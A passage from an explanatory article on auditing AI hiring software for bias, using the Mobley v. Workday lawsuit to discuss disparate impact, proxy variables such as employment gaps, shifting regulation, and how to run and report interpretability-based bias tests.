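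*Mobley* is mainly about disparate impact. The judge allowed that claim and rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. According to the May 2025 order (reproduced by the legal database Midpage), the critical issue for the age claim is whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Comparing outcomes would address this more directly than a swap test. But the court postponed the question of whether any disparity comes from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences. Internal tests could help answer it if the parties had access to the models and the employers' settings.

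The case also concerns proxies. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as indicators of disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Both statements could be true, since a tool that never receives an applicant's medical history can still mark the applicant down for a gap caused by illness. The plaintiffs also say that Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

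An auditor could test the effect of an employment gap by changing the dates on a résumé. To find out whether the model treats the gap as a sign of illness or of missing experience, the auditor would have to test the model's internals using other health cues. Obvious ones to include would be medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, which the law firm Duane Morris says the complaint also mentions.

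Federal support for such cases has weakened, but private claims continue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the guidance it relied on has since disappeared. An April 2025 executive order also steered federal agencies away from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The hearing on whether *Mobley* can proceed as a class action is due on 9 March 2027.

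States are also passing their own rules. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the EU's AI Act had postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

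### Running the tests and reporting them

If an internal test is worthwhile, the auditor searches for the variable in the version of the network that the company uses and runs the controls for false positives, such as copying the whole layer and repeating the search for an absurd hypothesis. Correcting for the number of searches is especially important, because testing five protected attributes across 30 layers and four subspace sizes already takes 600 searches. Weerts and colleagues warn of the same problem in searches for proxies among combinations of features and subgroups. The auditor should therefore set aside some applications and use them only to test the candidates that pass these checks.

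Those applications should resemble the real ones. Randomly generated profiles may combine qualifications that rarely occur together, and a postcode may indicate race in one city but not in another. Averages over all applicants can also hide bias. If a tool favours one group for office jobs and another for warehouse jobs, the differences may cancel out. Sellers cites Stanford research showing that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit on aggregate figures and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

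The result may not hold after the system is updated. Workday bought the company behind two of the disputed features in 2024, after the lawsuit had begun. After each update, an auditor can resubmit the same applications and see which decisions changed. The internal test is harder to repeat, because retraining can move a variable to different directions or another layer. A lower IIA on the old subspace wouldn't show that the network had stopped using the variable, so the auditor would have to search for it again.

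Joshi and colleagues recommend that the written report state the quantity the test was meant to measure, the interventions it covered and the explanations it couldn't distinguish. An auditor of the toy lending network might write that copying h2 between applicants changed the decision as predicted in every pair. The auditor might add that the test covered only applicants whose postcode matched their group, so it couldn't distinguish an effect of group from an effect of postcode.

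The tests a company allows determine what the auditor can distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. If the company let the auditor submit a few invented applicants whose postcode and group don't match, the auditor could settle the question in the example without examining the network's internals.
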